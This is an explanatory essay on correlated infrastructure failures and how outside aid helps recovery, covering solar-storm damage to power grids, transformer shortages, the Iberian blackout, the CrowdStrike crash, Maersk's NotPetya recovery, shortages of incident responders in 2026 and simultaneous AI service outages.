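The storms that threaten grids usually begin with a coronal mass ejection, an eruption that throws a cloud of magnetised, electrically charged gas away from the Sun. *A physics-engineering-economic model coupling approach for estimating the socioeconomic impacts* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024) gives typical speeds of 20 to 3,000 kilometres a second. Even at the top speed, a cloud would take about 14 hours to reach the Earth, so grid operators get some warning. But the harm depends heavily on which way the cloud's magnetic field points, and forecasters can't measure that until the cloud passes spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, usually less than an hour before it arrives.

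If the cloud's magnetic field points south, it connects with the Earth's, and energy flows into the space around the planet. Charged particles then drive strong, fluctuating electric currents through the upper atmosphere, mostly near the poles. These currents make the magnetic field at ground level fluctuate, which produces an electric field in the ground. This electric field is strongest where the rock conducts electricity poorly, and it generally weakens towards the equator.

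A long power line gives the resulting current an easier path than rock does. Engineers connect many large transformers to the ground, so current can enter the line through a transformer at one end and return to the ground through a transformer at the other. In the simplest case:

voltage along the line = electric field × length of the line

current = voltage ÷ resistance of the whole path

An electric field of 2 volts per kilometre acting along a 100-kilometre line produces 200 volts. If the line, the transformers and the ground connections have a total resistance of 2.5 ohms, an invented but plausible figure, the current is 80 amperes. That is about 27 amperes in each of the line's three phases, or sets of wires.

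Although a big line normally carries hundreds of amperes or more, a storm current of 27 amperes can be harmful because it changes so slowly. Ordinary grid current reverses direction 100 or 120 times a second, magnetising a transformer's iron core first one way and then the other. The storm current takes between ten seconds and a quarter of an hour to complete a cycle, so it acts on the core as an almost steady push in one direction. As a result, the core reaches the limit of how strongly it can be magnetised during half of every ordinary cycle, which engineers call half-cycle saturation.

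When the core saturates, some of the magnetic field leaks out and heats nearby metal parts, which can shorten the transformer's life or ruin it. A saturated transformer also draws much more reactive power, the part of the electricity supply that sustains voltage, so the grid's voltage sags. It also distorts the current's smooth wave, which can make protective switches disconnect healthy equipment.

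The grid can lose voltage in seconds, whereas overheating takes longer. Rivers, Gajewski and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms*, calculate the temperature of a vulnerable part with this formula:

temperature = oil temperature + final rise × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here t is how long the current has flowed, the final rise is how much hotter the part would get if the current never stopped, and τ measures how slowly it heats. The researchers assume the oil is at 90°C. Suppose the final rise is 100°C and τ is ten minutes. The part reaches 108°C after two minutes and 185°C after half an hour. The researchers set the safe limit at 180°C for transformers up to 25 years old, 160°C for those up to 40, and 140°C for older ones, which make up 39 percent of the stock in their data. In this example, a two-minute burst stays within all three limits, but half an hour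 exceeds even the limit for the newest group. The most extreme currents that Oughton and colleagues describe, around 300 amperes, last only a minute or two.

### Quebec in 1989

On 13 March 1989 a geomagnetic storm, a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field, blacked out the Canadian province of Quebec. The province was unusually exposed because much of it lies on rock that conducts electricity badly, and its power company, Hydro-Québec, carries electricity about 1,000 kilometres south from its northern dams. The storm saturated transformers, which distorted the current, and protective switches disconnected the devices that held the voltage steady on those long lines. The lines then tripped, the rest of the grid could not make up the loss, and the system collapsed about 92 seconds after the trouble began.

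About six million people lost power, but Hydro-Québec reconnected most customers within nine hours, and the neighbouring grids in Canada and the United States kept running. Oughton and colleagues cite estimates of $6.5 million in damaged equipment and $13.2 million in economic losses, which is little for a province-wide blackout. The grid's quick collapse probably limited the damage, because a transformer stops saturating once it no longer carries ordinary grid current.

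The same storm ruined a large transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, although the grid there stayed on. The plant's owner found a suitable spare at an unfinished nuclear plant in Washington State and had it working in about six weeks. This outside aid depended on luck, because only one company needed a transformer of that sort and another happened to own one that fitted.

### The storm of May 2024

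The storm of May 2024 was the strongest since 2003. Grid operators noticed irregular voltages and some equipment tripped, but there was no major blackout and no known widespread transformer failure. New Zealand's grid operator, Transpower, switched off some lines as a precaution. Satellite navigation was disrupted more, and farmers in the American Midwest had to stop their GPS-guided tractors in the middle of the planting season.

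Oughton and colleagues calculate that currents in American transformers peaked at about 32 amperes per phase during the May 2024 storm. They expect a peak four times as high in a once-in-100-years storm and ten times as high in a once-in-1,000-years storm. The May 2024 storm is therefore good evidence that grids can withstand a strong storm, but it provides little evidence about how they would fare in an extreme one.

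### Will the grid switch off or burn out?

The most alarming estimate came from John Kappenman of the consulting firm Metatech, in a 2010 study for the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. He simulated a storm in which the magnetic field changed about ten times as fast as in the one that hit Quebec. He found that more than 300 of the largest American transformers were at risk of failure or permanent damage, and that the grid would probably collapse across regions with more than 130 million people. A 2008 workshop report from the US National Research Council, which drew on his earlier work, put the cost at $1 trillion to $2 trillion in the first year and the time to full recovery at four to ten years.

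The figure of 130 million includes everyone who would lose power when the grid collapsed. Many would get it back once engineers had restarted the undamaged parts, so not all of them would wait years for electricity.

NERC, the grid regulator, came to a very different view in its 2012 report on geomagnetic storms. It judged that the most likely worst outcome was a voltage collapse, as in Quebec, followed by a restart within hours or days. It expected some transformers to fail, mainly old ones or those with vulnerable designs, but not hundreds at once. NERC began as an association of utilities, which would have to pay for any protection it required, so it had some reason to favour the milder view, though that doesn't make the view wrong.

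Part of the disagreement is about how strong a storm can be. David Roodman reviewed the evidence for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2015. He thought that Kappenman's factor of ten was poorly supported and that the historical record suggested a factor closer to two. The strongest storm on record, the Carrington event of 1859, happened before electricity grids existed, so nobody knows from experience what it would do to one.

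If voltage collapses within a minute or two, the transformers shut down before they get very hot. If operators keep the grid running through hours of strong currents, customers keep their power for longer, but the transformers have more time to overheat. A grid that fails easily could therefore suffer less lasting damage in an extreme storm than one that keeps running.

Quebec and May 2024 both fit NERC's account, but some damage can develop slowly and escape notice in the days after a storm. Rivers and colleagues cite work by the engineers Trevor Gaunt and Gerhard Coetzee on transformers in South Africa, a region that experts had wrongly thought was at low risk. The transformers failed after the storms of late 2003, some of them months later. Utilities can manage a few such failures, but if there were many, those whose transformers failed late could find that the spares had already gone.

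### What two newer models find

Oughton and colleagues linked models of the storm, the grid and the economy. They used public data to map the American high-voltage network, including 3,685 substations. They estimated the electric field in the ground from magnetic measurements of storms since 1985, extrapolated to rarer storms, and used the field and the map to calculate the current in each transformer. They assumed that a failed transformer stops all economic output in the area it serves, and added the losses of businesses elsewhere that depend on that output.

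Nobody knows which transformers would fail, so the researchers treat any that carries more than 75 amperes per phase as at risk and vary the number that fail from none of these to all of them. Their middle cost estimate roughly corresponds to half of them failing.

| Storm expected once in | Transformers at risk | People affected if all fail | Daily loss, middle estimate | Daily loss, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
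| 100 years | 11 | 3.1 million | $0.62 billion | $0.09–1.09 billion |
| 250 years | 33 | 5.6 million | $0.80 billion | $0.22–1.46 billion |
| 500 years | 63 | 9.8 million | $1.33 billion | $0.20–2.52 billion |
| 1,000 years | 105 | 14.3 million | $1.81 billion | $0.21–3.33 billion |

The paper's summary gives much larger losses, of $6 billion to more than $10 billion a day. Those figures assume that transformers can fail at only 25 amperes, which would put more than 500 at risk in the 1,000-year storm. That limit looks too low, at least for brief peaks, because the researchers calculated that currents exceeded it in May 2024, and no wave of failures followed. Even a limit of 75 amperes may be too pessimistic. NERC requires owners to check how hot a transformer would get at that level, but a transformer above it may still be safe.

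Another reason the researchers call their estimates optimistic is that they leave out cascades. One failed substation can overload its neighbours, and a storm can bring down the voltage without overheating anything. But hospitals, data centres and many companies have generators, so a power cut wouldn't stop all output in an area. Predicting a 1,000-year storm from 39 years of measurements also requires a lot of extrapolation.

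Oughton and colleagues report losses per day because experts disagree so much about how long repairs would take. At the middle estimate for the 1,000-year storm, a week without power would cost about $13 billion. Two years without power, a common wait for a large transformer, would cost about $1.3 trillion if no one were reconnected in the meantime. The length of the outage affects the total loss far more than whether the storm is a 500-year or a 1,000-year one.

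Rivers and colleagues, who work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies global catastrophes, estimated how many people would lose power for months or years. They adjusted 37 years of magnetic measurements from Fresno, California, for the latitude and rock of other places, and calculated the currents in the grids of Europe and North America. They then estimated how many transformers would overheat, using test results for 42 transformer types and the temperature limits for transformers of different ages.

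For a storm that comes once in 10,000 years, they found that 7.4 million people in Europe and 4.1 million in North America would lose power long term, about 1 percent of each region's population. They conclude that a complete worldwide outage does not seem possible under their assumptions.

The most important of those assumptions is that every place has spares for 33 percent of its transformers, so a place suffers a long outage in the model only if more than 33 percent fail. The figure comes from a remark in the Metatech report about a common practice in which a utility uses three single-phase transformers side by side, one for each phase, and buys a fourth as a spare. But most large transformers handle all three phases in one unit, and utilities have no such practice for those. By the researchers' own figures, fewer than three in ten large transformers on the American grid are single-phase.

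The model's threshold of 33 percent of transformers lost is probably too high for the grid as a whole. With fewer spares, more places would have long outages. The model also assumes that a district losing 33 percent of its transformers has no long outage, while one losing 34 percent loses all its power. Real utilities could often ration the remaining supply. If a district could meet only two-thirds of its demand, rotating power cuts could give everyone electricity for about two-thirds of the day.

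Oughton and colleagues estimate that a 1,000-year storm would put 14.3 million Americans at risk. That is more than three times as many people as Rivers and colleagues expect to lose power in all of North America in a much rarer storm. Spares probably explain much of the difference, since Oughton and colleagues ignore them and don't say how long each outage lasts. Both teams model only overheating, so neither can tell whether the voltage would collapse first.

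On the evidence, a wide but short blackout is more likely than a long one, though a few places may suffer lasting damage. By the estimates, that damage could still leave several million people without grid power for months, which would be far worse than anything that followed Sandy.

### Why a spare often doesn't fit

Manufacturers build most large power transformers to order, to suit the voltages, space and connections at one site. They make an average of only about 1.3 units of each design (Pereira, 2026, *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*), so at least seven in ten designs must be built only once. A utility that loses a transformer may find dozens of spares around the country and still be unable to use any of them without months of changes to its substation.

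In 2020 a utility waited months for a new transformer, but by 2024 it could wait two to four years, according to NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report from a council of industry leaders that advises the US president. The council quotes the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie, which put the average wait at 120 weeks in 2024, up from about 50 in 2021, and the wait for large transformers at 80 to 210 weeks. One American factory had a five-year waiting list. The manufacturer Hitachi Energy later told Utility Dive that transmission-scale transformers took three to six years.

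Some of that time is spent in a queue. After a disaster, governments could ask manufacturers to put emergency orders first, and a handful of replacements would arrive much sooner. This would help less if a storm destroyed a hundred transformers in the United States and others in Canada and northern Europe, because all of those orders would go to the front of the same queue. The US Department of Energy's *Electric Grid Supply Chain Review* found that the country had little or no capacity to make many critical grid components, so American utilities would compete with foreign ones for factory time, as buyers did for masks in 2020.

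The recovery-time formula needs a change to cover this:

recovery time = the longer of (repair work ÷ crews) and (wait for the transformer + time to install it)

If the region in the earlier example also needs a transformer that takes 120 weeks to arrive, recovery will take more than two years even with the 4,000 visiting crews. A compatible spare already in the region would help far more than the crews.

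Utilities can't easily keep enough spare transformers themselves. GAO's *Electricity Grid* (2023), a report from the US Congress's audit office, found that the cost of buying and moving large transformers prevents some utilities from keeping any spares. The largest weigh hundreds of tonnes and need special railway wagons. Moving one takes planning even in normal conditions, and a long blackout would also disrupt trains and road crews.

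Companies have set up several schemes to share the cost. Members of the Edison Electric Institute's Spare Transformer Equipment Program must sell spares to a member in need, but only after a terrorist attack that leads the president to declare an emergency, so a solar storm would not trigger the obligation. SpareConnect puts utilities that need equipment in touch with others that might have it, and leaves them to agree on terms. Several utilities founded Grid Assurance, which buys and stores transformers for its subscribers and covers solar storms as well as attacks. According to GAO, the Energy Department had identified ways to help such efforts, including encouraging smaller utilities to join.

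Grid Assurance is closest to a real reserve, since its spares are not part of another utility's plans. The others work like mutual aid. After a storm that weakened transformers across the North, a utility might well want to keep its spare until it had inspected its own equipment, as utilities did with their crews before Sandy. It could take months to be sure that equipment was sound, if the damage developed as slowly as it seems to have in South Africa.

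A region can avoid having to replace transformers by protecting them, which requires no help from neighbours on the day of the storm. Devices fitted between a transformer and the ground can block the storm current, though Oughton and colleagues note that few are in use. Rivers and colleagues acknowledge that Sweden has strengthened its grid against solar storms, but their model leaves this out. Operators who get a warning can also postpone maintenance, bring idle lines back into service and reduce the load on vulnerable transformers.

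### Restarting a dead grid

Even if the transformers survive, engineers still have to restart the grid. This is difficult because most power stations need outside electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. In a black start, engineers begin with stations that can start on their own. Many of these are hydroelectric plants, where a battery or a small diesel generator can open the gates to let water turn the turbines.

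The first station sends power along a line to a second station, which uses it to start. Operators then connect customers a few at a time, because supply and demand have to match at every moment. This small working network is called an island. Several islands can grow at once in different parts of the country, and operators join them when their currents are synchronized.

Small electrical islands are fragile. If an island supplies 100 megawatts and 10 megawatts of rooftop solar panels unexpectedly reconnect, supply is suddenly 10 percent too high and the island may collapse. The same 10 megawatts would make no noticeable difference to a grid that supplies 30,000 megawatts.

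Restoring power is much easier when a neighbouring grid is still live. If the line between the two grids is intact, the neighbour can send electricity across the border within minutes, and its size lets it absorb mistakes that would bring down a small, isolated section of grid. This kind of outside aid doesn't require crews to travel or be housed.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power completely on 28 April 2025, for reasons unrelated to solar activity. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary from the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, describes the final report of a 49-member expert panel, which found no single cause. Voltage in Spain rose too high, protective systems disconnected generators, and each disconnection raised the voltage further. More than 2.5 gigawatts of generation went offline in about 78 seconds, according to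 Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a trade-press account of the final report. This failure spread as a cascade, which a solar storm can also set off, but a storm disturbs many places directly as well.

The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, so France could help at once. The table uses the times that ENTSO-E (2025) published soon after the blackout, in Spanish local time.

| Time | Event |
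|---|---|
| 12:33 | Spain and Portugal lose power |
| 12:44 | First line from France carries power into Spain |
| 13:04 | The link from Morocco carries power into Spain |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants have begun black starts |
| 13:35 | A second French connection, in the east, is live |
| 16:11 | First successful black start in Portugal |
| 17:26 | Second successful black start in Portugal |
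| 18:36 | First line from Spain carries power into Portugal |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully restored |

Spain had live voltage from abroad 11 minutes after the collapse. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, says it arrived a minute earlier and that the first substation on the peninsula to regain power was Hernani, near the French border. By 7 a.m. the next day, the grid was again supplying 99.95 percent of demand, according to operator figures reported by Enginyers Industrials de Catalunya (2025), an association of Catalan engineers. The association considers the voltage from France and Morocco and the self-starting hydroelectric plants vital to the restart.

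Spain began restoring power through its links to France and Morocco and added black starts afterwards, according to Gouverneur (2025) in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, a presentation of the panel's earlier factual report. Portugal, whose only neighbour was also blacked out, began with black starts at two power stations and got help from Spain later.

Black-start attempts failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring zones, Power Magazine reports. Local distribution companies and power stations lost voice communications, though the national grid operators kept theirs. Solar and wind generation that operators couldn't control made some electrical islands unstable. The panel recommended realistic black-start tests at least every three years, and at least 24 hours of backup communications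 that don't rely on public telephone networks.

### If the neighbours had been dark too

Portugal's recovery gives some idea of what Spain would have faced without power from France and Morocco. Portugal's two black-start stations, which can start without power from the grid, failed at first, and it took more than three and a half hours to get one running. Portugal still finished restoring its transmission grid before Spain did, but it is a much smaller country and had Spanish power for the last six hours of the work, so this doesn't show that outside links make little difference. Its recovery does suggest that a country with intact equipment and a few black-start stations can expect to restore power in hours rather than weeks, even when its neighbour has none to send.

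Spain would probably have restarted its grid from its own hydroelectric plants. Power Peak Digest reports that eight black-start islands were running there by 15:30. But the six areas where black starts failed relied on power from neighbouring zones, and some of those zones would have come back later without the foreign links. Portugal would then have waited longer for Spain. Each delay also makes the next step harder, because the batteries that run substations and telephones keep draining. An operator who can't reach a power station by telephone may have to send someone by road, through streets without traffic lights.

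A solar storm would add difficulties that Spain and Portugal didn't have. It can last for more than a day and come in several waves, so the next wave might bring down a part of the grid that operators had restarted. A black start also needs a working path from the first station to the next, and a burnt-out transformer can block it. Engineers would then have to find another route or start from another station, and they might not discover the damage until they tried to use the transformer.

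But the storm would probably not black out every neighbour, because its effects usually weaken towards the equator. In the 1,000-year storm that Oughton and colleagues modelled, most of the American transformers at risk are in the Northeast and the upper Midwest. Only two are in Georgia, the southernmost state on the list, and none are in Texas or on the west coast. Crews from those places could travel to help, and some of their spares might fit.

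Sending electricity would be harder because the United States has three largely separate grids, in the east, the west and Texas, with only small links between them. Nearly all the transformers at risk in the model belong to the eastern grid. If the southern half of that grid kept running, it could help restart the northern half, much as France helped Spain. If the whole eastern grid collapsed, engineers would have to restart most of it using its own power stations.

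## The CrowdStrike failure and other faults in shared software

A faulty software update can reach every place that runs the software, however far apart, whereas a solar storm usually leaves some places unaffected. On 19 July 2024 an update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and other organisations around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but many customers took days to recover because somebody had to repair the crashed machines one at a time.

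### How one file crashed so many machines

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack. The software installed on each machine, called a sensor, runs deep inside Windows so that malicious software can't easily switch it off. If software at this level crashes, Windows stops too, whereas Windows can close an ordinary program that crashes and keep running.

CrowdStrike regularly sends its sensors small files that specify what to look for. It released the faulty one at 04:09 UTC to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file required the sensor to check 21 pieces of information, but the sensor's code supplied only 20, a mismatch that The Hacker News (2024) describes as the most prominent of several errors. When the sensor looked for the twenty-first item, it read memory it should not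 have, and Windows crashed. Earlier files of this type had worked because they never checked that item. CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

Linux and Apple computers don't use the file, so they kept running. Fewer than 1 percent of Windows machines crashed, but the disruption was wide because many companies that run critical services used CrowdStrike, Microsoft said in a statement quoted by GeekWire. A bank and a hospital on different continents might have shared almost nothing except their security software, but that was enough for both to fail on the same morning.

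Customers could guard against bad updates by running an older version of the sensor, but these small files went to everyone at once, regardless of that choice. CrowdStrike has since started releasing them in stages, so that a faulty file doesn't reach every machine at the same time. If it had sent this one to 1 percent of machines and waited two hours, roughly 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and its engineers would have had time to stop the release. But staging also makes most customers wait longer for protection against a new attack.

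### Copying a fix and installing it

At 05:27 UTC CrowdStrike replaced the file with a good one, which protected any machine that had not yet received the bad one. But a crashed machine loaded the bad file each time it restarted, and usually crashed again before it could download the replacement. Microsoft said that some customers had recovered machines by restarting them repeatedly, as many as 15 times. Otherwise a technician had to start the machine in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows that doesn't load the sensor, and delete the file.

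Disk encryption made this harder. Many companies use BitLocker, a Windows feature that stops a thief from reading the disk of a stolen laptop. An encrypted machine may require a 48-digit recovery key before anyone can repair it. Companies often keep these keys on a central server. Some of those servers had crashed too, so technicians first had to revive them or find the keys elsewhere. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported a possible workaround that emerged within days.

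The recovery-time formula can be adapted to this kind of failure:

recovery time = time to make and copy the fix + (crashed machines × time per machine ÷ technicians)

If a company has 10,000 crashed machines that each take 15 minutes to repair, 50 technicians working ten hours a day need five days to repair them all. Another 50 technicians would cut that to two and a half days. If CrowdStrike had produced the fix in ten minutes instead of 78, the company would have finished about an hour earlier, or sooner still if the faster fix had kept some of its machines from crashing.

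CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said that more than 97 percent of Windows sensors were back online by 25 July. By the evening of 29 July, the number online was about 99 percent of what it had been before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). That number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so recovery was practically complete by then.

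These percentages seem to count every Windows sensor, including those on machines that never crashed, which makes the repair look faster than it was. If a third of the machines had crashed, for example, 97 percent online would mean that 9 percent of the crashed machines were still down after six days.

Delta Air Lines took longer to recover than its main American rivals, cancelling about 7,000 flights over five days while the others were mostly back to normal within two or three. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said the airline had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Even after the computers restarted, the system that matches crews to flights was far behind, because pilots and cabin staff were no longer where it had last recorded them. Repairing a machine takes minutes, but clearing the backlog can take days. Delta put its losses at more than $500 million, according to Fortune (2024).

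The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the failure cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses, of which insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent. Parametrix modelled this figure and published it within a week of the crash, and it leaves out smaller companies and the rest of the world.

### What took the place of outside aid

Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to work with customers and helped CrowdStrike automate the repair. It also shared information with Google and Amazon, its main competitors in cloud computing, about the effects they were seeing across the industry, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*. Microsoft did this although the faulty update was not its own, as it noted in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

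The engineers could not have repaired all the machines in person. Even 500 of them, each repairing one machine every 15 minutes for eight hours a day, would have needed about a year and a half. They were more useful writing instructions and tools, such as a program that a technician could put on a USB stick to delete the file automatically. Unlike a ventilator, which California could lend to only one state at a time, the same repair program could serve every customer in the world on the same day, so nobody had to decide whether New York or London needed it more.

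The customers' own staff made most of the repairs by hand, which was possible because the update had damaged nothing else. The buildings had power, the roads were open and the staff were well. The steps were also simple enough for an office worker to follow over the telephone, so companies had far more potential helpers than technicians. In the meantime, some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand and some hospitals went back to paper records. These fallbacks were slow, but they only had to last a few days.

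Offers of help were not always useful. Microsoft's lawyers said Delta had turned down repeated offers of free help, probably because the crew system it was struggling with ran on other companies' technology. CrowdStrike made a similar claim, and Delta's lawyers replied that CrowdStrike's chief executive had offered help almost four days into the crisis, when most critical systems were working again. Both sides were preparing for a lawsuit, so neither account is neutral. But an engineer who knows Windows can't do much to fix a crew schedule, just as a line crew can't replace a burnt-out transformer.

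### Maersk and the server in Ghana

The CrowdStrike update left customers' data intact. The Danish shipping company Maersk fared much worse in June 2017, when malicious software called NotPetya scrambled its data beyond recovery. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military hackers, had hijacked the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program. Once inside a company, NotPetya spread by itself from machine to machine. The attack therefore began as a common-mode failure among users of one program and continued as a cascade.

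Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but not of its domain controllers, the servers that record who is allowed to use which part of the network. It had about 150 domain controllers around the world, which constantly copied their records to each other. This protected the records against a fire or a broken disk at one site, but not against software that could reach all the controllers, and NotPetya wiped every one that was switched on.

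A local power cut had disconnected one of Maersk's domain controllers, in Ghana, before NotPetya struck, Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018. The internet connection was too slow to send its data to the recovery centre in England, and nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa. An employee flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague at the airport, who took it to London. Much of this comes from employees who spoke anonymously, so the details are less certain than the scale of the damage, which Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, described publicly. He said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days.

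Maersk also had plenty of outside aid. According to Greenberg, as many as 200 people from the consulting firm Deloitte worked in the recovery centre at a time, alongside up to 400 from Maersk, and staff bought up laptops from local shops. NotPetya hit several other large companies that week, but most of the world's businesses were unharmed, so Maersk could still hire consultants and buy laptops.

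The consultants could not have recreated the missing records quickly, though. Maersk needed a surviving copy, and had one by luck. A company can get the same protection deliberately by keeping a recent copy disconnected from its network. That copy works as a reserve because an attack that destroys every connected machine can't reach it. It costs far less than a warehouse of transformers, but someone has to keep it up to date and check that it works.

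### Borrowing specialists

A company under attack also needs people who can find out how the intruders got in, remove them and make sure they have gone. The American electricity industry tried to extend its tradition of sharing line crews to this kind of work. After a large exercise in 2015, a council of utility executives that works with the federal government set up a programme called Cyber Mutual Assistance, which electric and gas companies can join for free. A member that suffers or expects a cyberattack can ask the others for specialists, advice or equipment, and each decides whether to help. Members sign a confidentiality agreement in advance so that lawyers don't have to negotiate one during an attack.

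Cyber specialists can often help remotely, which avoids the travel that slows line crews. But they are harder to share between companies, because two utilities may run their networks on quite different control systems. The host utility also has to give outsiders access to the systems it is trying to protect. Stockton's worry that utilities would not release line crews during a nationwide cyberattack applies at least as strongly to cyber specialists.

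Most companies outside such programmes hire specialists from commercial incident-response firms. This form of outside aid works as long as the firms' customers don't all need help at once, but in October 2026 many did. On 29 October the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims in a day as it had from January to June, its chief executive, Guy Segal, told Reuters. Reuters surveyed 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms, and most reported steep increases in breaches, which they linked to hackers' use of AI tools. Many put the rise at 30 to 100 percent, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Segal also said that when one American company tried to pay its ransom, the criminals replied that they were too busy and asked it to wait.

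Increases of this size can quickly use up a firm's spare capacity. Suppose a firm's investigators are normally busy 90 percent of the time, so they can take on 11 percent more work. Incidents at the consulting firm Kroll rose 72 percent compared with the previous October. If demand for the investigators rose by the same percentage, they would have to refuse about a third of the work offered to them.

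But the surge was uneven. Sophos and Huntress handled no more incidents than a year earlier, although Sophos billed 23 percent more hours, which suggests that each incident took more work. Rapid7 had 41 percent more incidents but no more severe ones, and Christiaan Beek, a vice president there, was wary of the claim that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. All of these firms sell protection against hackers, so they have some interest in reports of rising demand. But turning customers away costs a firm money, so Segal's account is more convincing than a general warning would be.

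The shortage was still in the news three weeks later, when McMillan (2026) wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that incident responders had so much work that they were turning away business (*What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*, 18 November).

This shortage differs from the one after the CrowdStrike crash in 2024, when every victim had the same fault, so one set of instructions worked for all of them. After a wave of separate break-ins, an investigator has to work out what happened at each company and can reuse little of that work at the next. A software maker can send a patch to all its customers at once to close a security hole, but the patch won't remove an intruder who is already inside. AI tools may let each investigator handle more cases, though evidently not fast enough to meet Sygnia's needs in October.

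### The outages of November 2026

Several large American organisations had serious technical failures within six days in mid-November 2026. The table lists the main ones, with dates and causes from the organisations, officials and press reports.

| Date | Organisation | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools failed worldwide | A hidden Windows defect that appeared under heavy load |
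| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights stopped nationwide for more than four hours | Replacement of old copper wire in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Customers' transactions were delayed | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departures were delayed | A technical problem unrelated to security |
| 17 November | Apple | The App Store and other services were disrupted | An internal update |
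| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network went down | Maintenance, including security patches |

Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights from Friday to Sunday, according to The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026). Some politicians and commentators suspected an attack because so many well-known services had failed within a week. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that the failures were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to Gooding's *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing* (2026). The companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures.

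Microsoft's failure is the best documented. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the defect affected the servers that connect users to their email. These servers stopped responding at North America's busiest time, when planned maintenance had taken some out of use and traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the rest. As servers failed, the system automatically moved their traffic elsewhere. This form of mutual aid normally keeps a service running, but all the servers of this type had the same defect, which appeared under heavy load, so the extra traffic presumably helped bring down more of them.

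Rushed security patches may still indirectly connect some of the outages. AI tools had been finding flaws in widely used software much faster than before, and organisations were hurrying to fix them before attackers could exploit them. Microsoft corrected more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Engineers sometimes install emergency patches within hours and without full testing. Clayton said that patches for PHP, a programming language used by many websites, had kept some of the NSA's systems from restarting properly, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Banking executives privately gave members of Congress a similar explanation, according to a *Washington Sun*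 report described in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The autumn rush to patch doesn't explain every case. The aviation agency blamed a wiring job, and Microsoft traced its outage to a network fix it began installing in the summer, before the rush. In the cases it does explain, the rush resembles the humidity in Rausand's room of gas detectors, because the systems failed at different times.

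The November failures had different immediate causes, so a fix for one would not have fixed the others. They also happened on different days and mostly in different organisations' own systems, so each organisation could rely on its own engineers and suppliers. A faster rush of patches could make that harder, because the engineers who repair a failed system are often also the ones installing the patches.

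## AI services and models that fail together

Most of the organisations whose systems failed in November 2026 had separate faults, which their own engineers could work on. Engineers increasingly use AI tools for this work, and those tools depend on models from a few companies. In a correlated AI failure, many AI systems fail at the same time for a shared reason. AI services may become unavailable, different models may make the same error, or copies of one model may misbehave in the same way.

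If a service is unavailable, a business can switch to another supplier. If the service's model makes an error, switching helps much less when the new supplier's model makes the same one, and the business may never notice the error. If copies of a model misbehave, their owner may have to turn them all off, which leaves customers without the service. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the failure of one model that many organisations use from the failure of several models together. Buying from two suppliers protects a bank if a single model fails, but not necessarily if several do.

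### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, overlapping outages cut many users off from three widely used AI services: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once, as Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway*. The table gives the companies' own times and explanations, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

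| Service | Start (Pacific time) | End | Duration | Company's stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | About 10:07 a.m. | 3 hours 37 minutes | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| Claude | About 6:30 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | About 2 hours 45 minutes | An infrastructure issue |
| ChatGPT | About 7:43 a.m. | About 8:17 a.m. | 34 minutes | A routing error |

So all three services were failing together for about half an hour. OpenAI and Anthropic reported higher error rates, so some requests still got through. ChatGPT had a second period of errors later that morning. OpenAI declared the problem resolved by 9:55, but warned that some people who controlled its coding tool, Codex, from a phone might still have to pair the device again.

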